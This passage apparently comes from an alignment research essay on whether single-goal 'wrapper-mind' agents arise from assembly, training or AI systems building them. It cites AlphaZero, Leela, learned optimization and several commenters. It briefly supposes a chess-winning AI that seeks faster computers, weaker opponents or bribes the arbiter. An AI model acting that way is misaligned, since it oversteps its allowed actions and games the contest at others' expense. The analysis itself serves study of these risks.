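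This objection applies to the scenario in which a narrow program suddenly becomes a general agent. It does not affect the assembly argument, because Jebari and Lundborg accept that people could in principle create general agency. Further training would also count as an outside influence if gradient descent can supply desires, as natural selection did.

It is also doubtful that AlphaZero's narrowness comes from its desires. Suppose a program had the same objective, to win at chess, but its model covered the whole world and it could act outside the board. To win more games, it might look for faster computers, weaker opponents or a way to bribe the arbiter. The desire to win would then direct its behavior in many contexts. AlphaZero doesn't do this because its model contains only board positions and its only actions are legal moves. Improving its play doesn't change either limit, so Jebari and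 Lundborg's conclusion about AlphaZero still holds.

### Whether training would produce the structure

The argument so far concerns agents that people assemble on purpose. Game programs are weaker evidence that training alone would produce the same structure. As Hubinger and colleagues noted in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a network has less to gain from learning to search if programmers have already written a search around it. If researchers found no internal search in AlphaZero's network, the hand-written search might be the reason. The same passage describes an intermediate case, in which people write the search and training supplies only the objective.

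Leela's network learned to look ahead even though the program already had a hand-written search algorithm, but nobody has shown that such a network organizes all its abilities around one goal.

Vladimir Nesov, another commenter on nostalgebraist's second post, described a third way wrapper-minds could arise. General AI systems might not start out as wrapper-minds but might build them later, because a wrapper-mind would be the most effective way to achieve whatever they wanted, and not building one would waste much of what they could have achieved. Nesov presented these as the standard reasons for taking the possibility seriously and said he didn't necessarily accept them. He does think it would eventually be a good idea for humans, or AI systems with human-like values, to build wrapper-minds to manage the universe.

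Turner asked why consistent decisions should require a wrapper-mind, and doubted that an agent that optimized one function over every possible outcome would be the best at achieving goals. Another commenter, interstice, suggested that a civilization of many human-like AI systems could bargain to reach decisions that looked from outside like those of a single wrapper-mind. The civilization's internal structure would be quite different, and interstice thought it would be safer to build. A small error in a wrapper-mind's goal could destroy everything of value, interstice argued, while a bargain among many agents might survive errors in their design.

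Game programs provide little evidence about Nesov's route, because AlphaZero and MuZero can only make moves in a game and can't choose to build other agents. If the route is realistic, though, the difficulties of assembly would affect AI systems as well as people. A system building a wrapper-mind for its own goals would first have to specify those goals, which might be as hard for it as it was for its makers.
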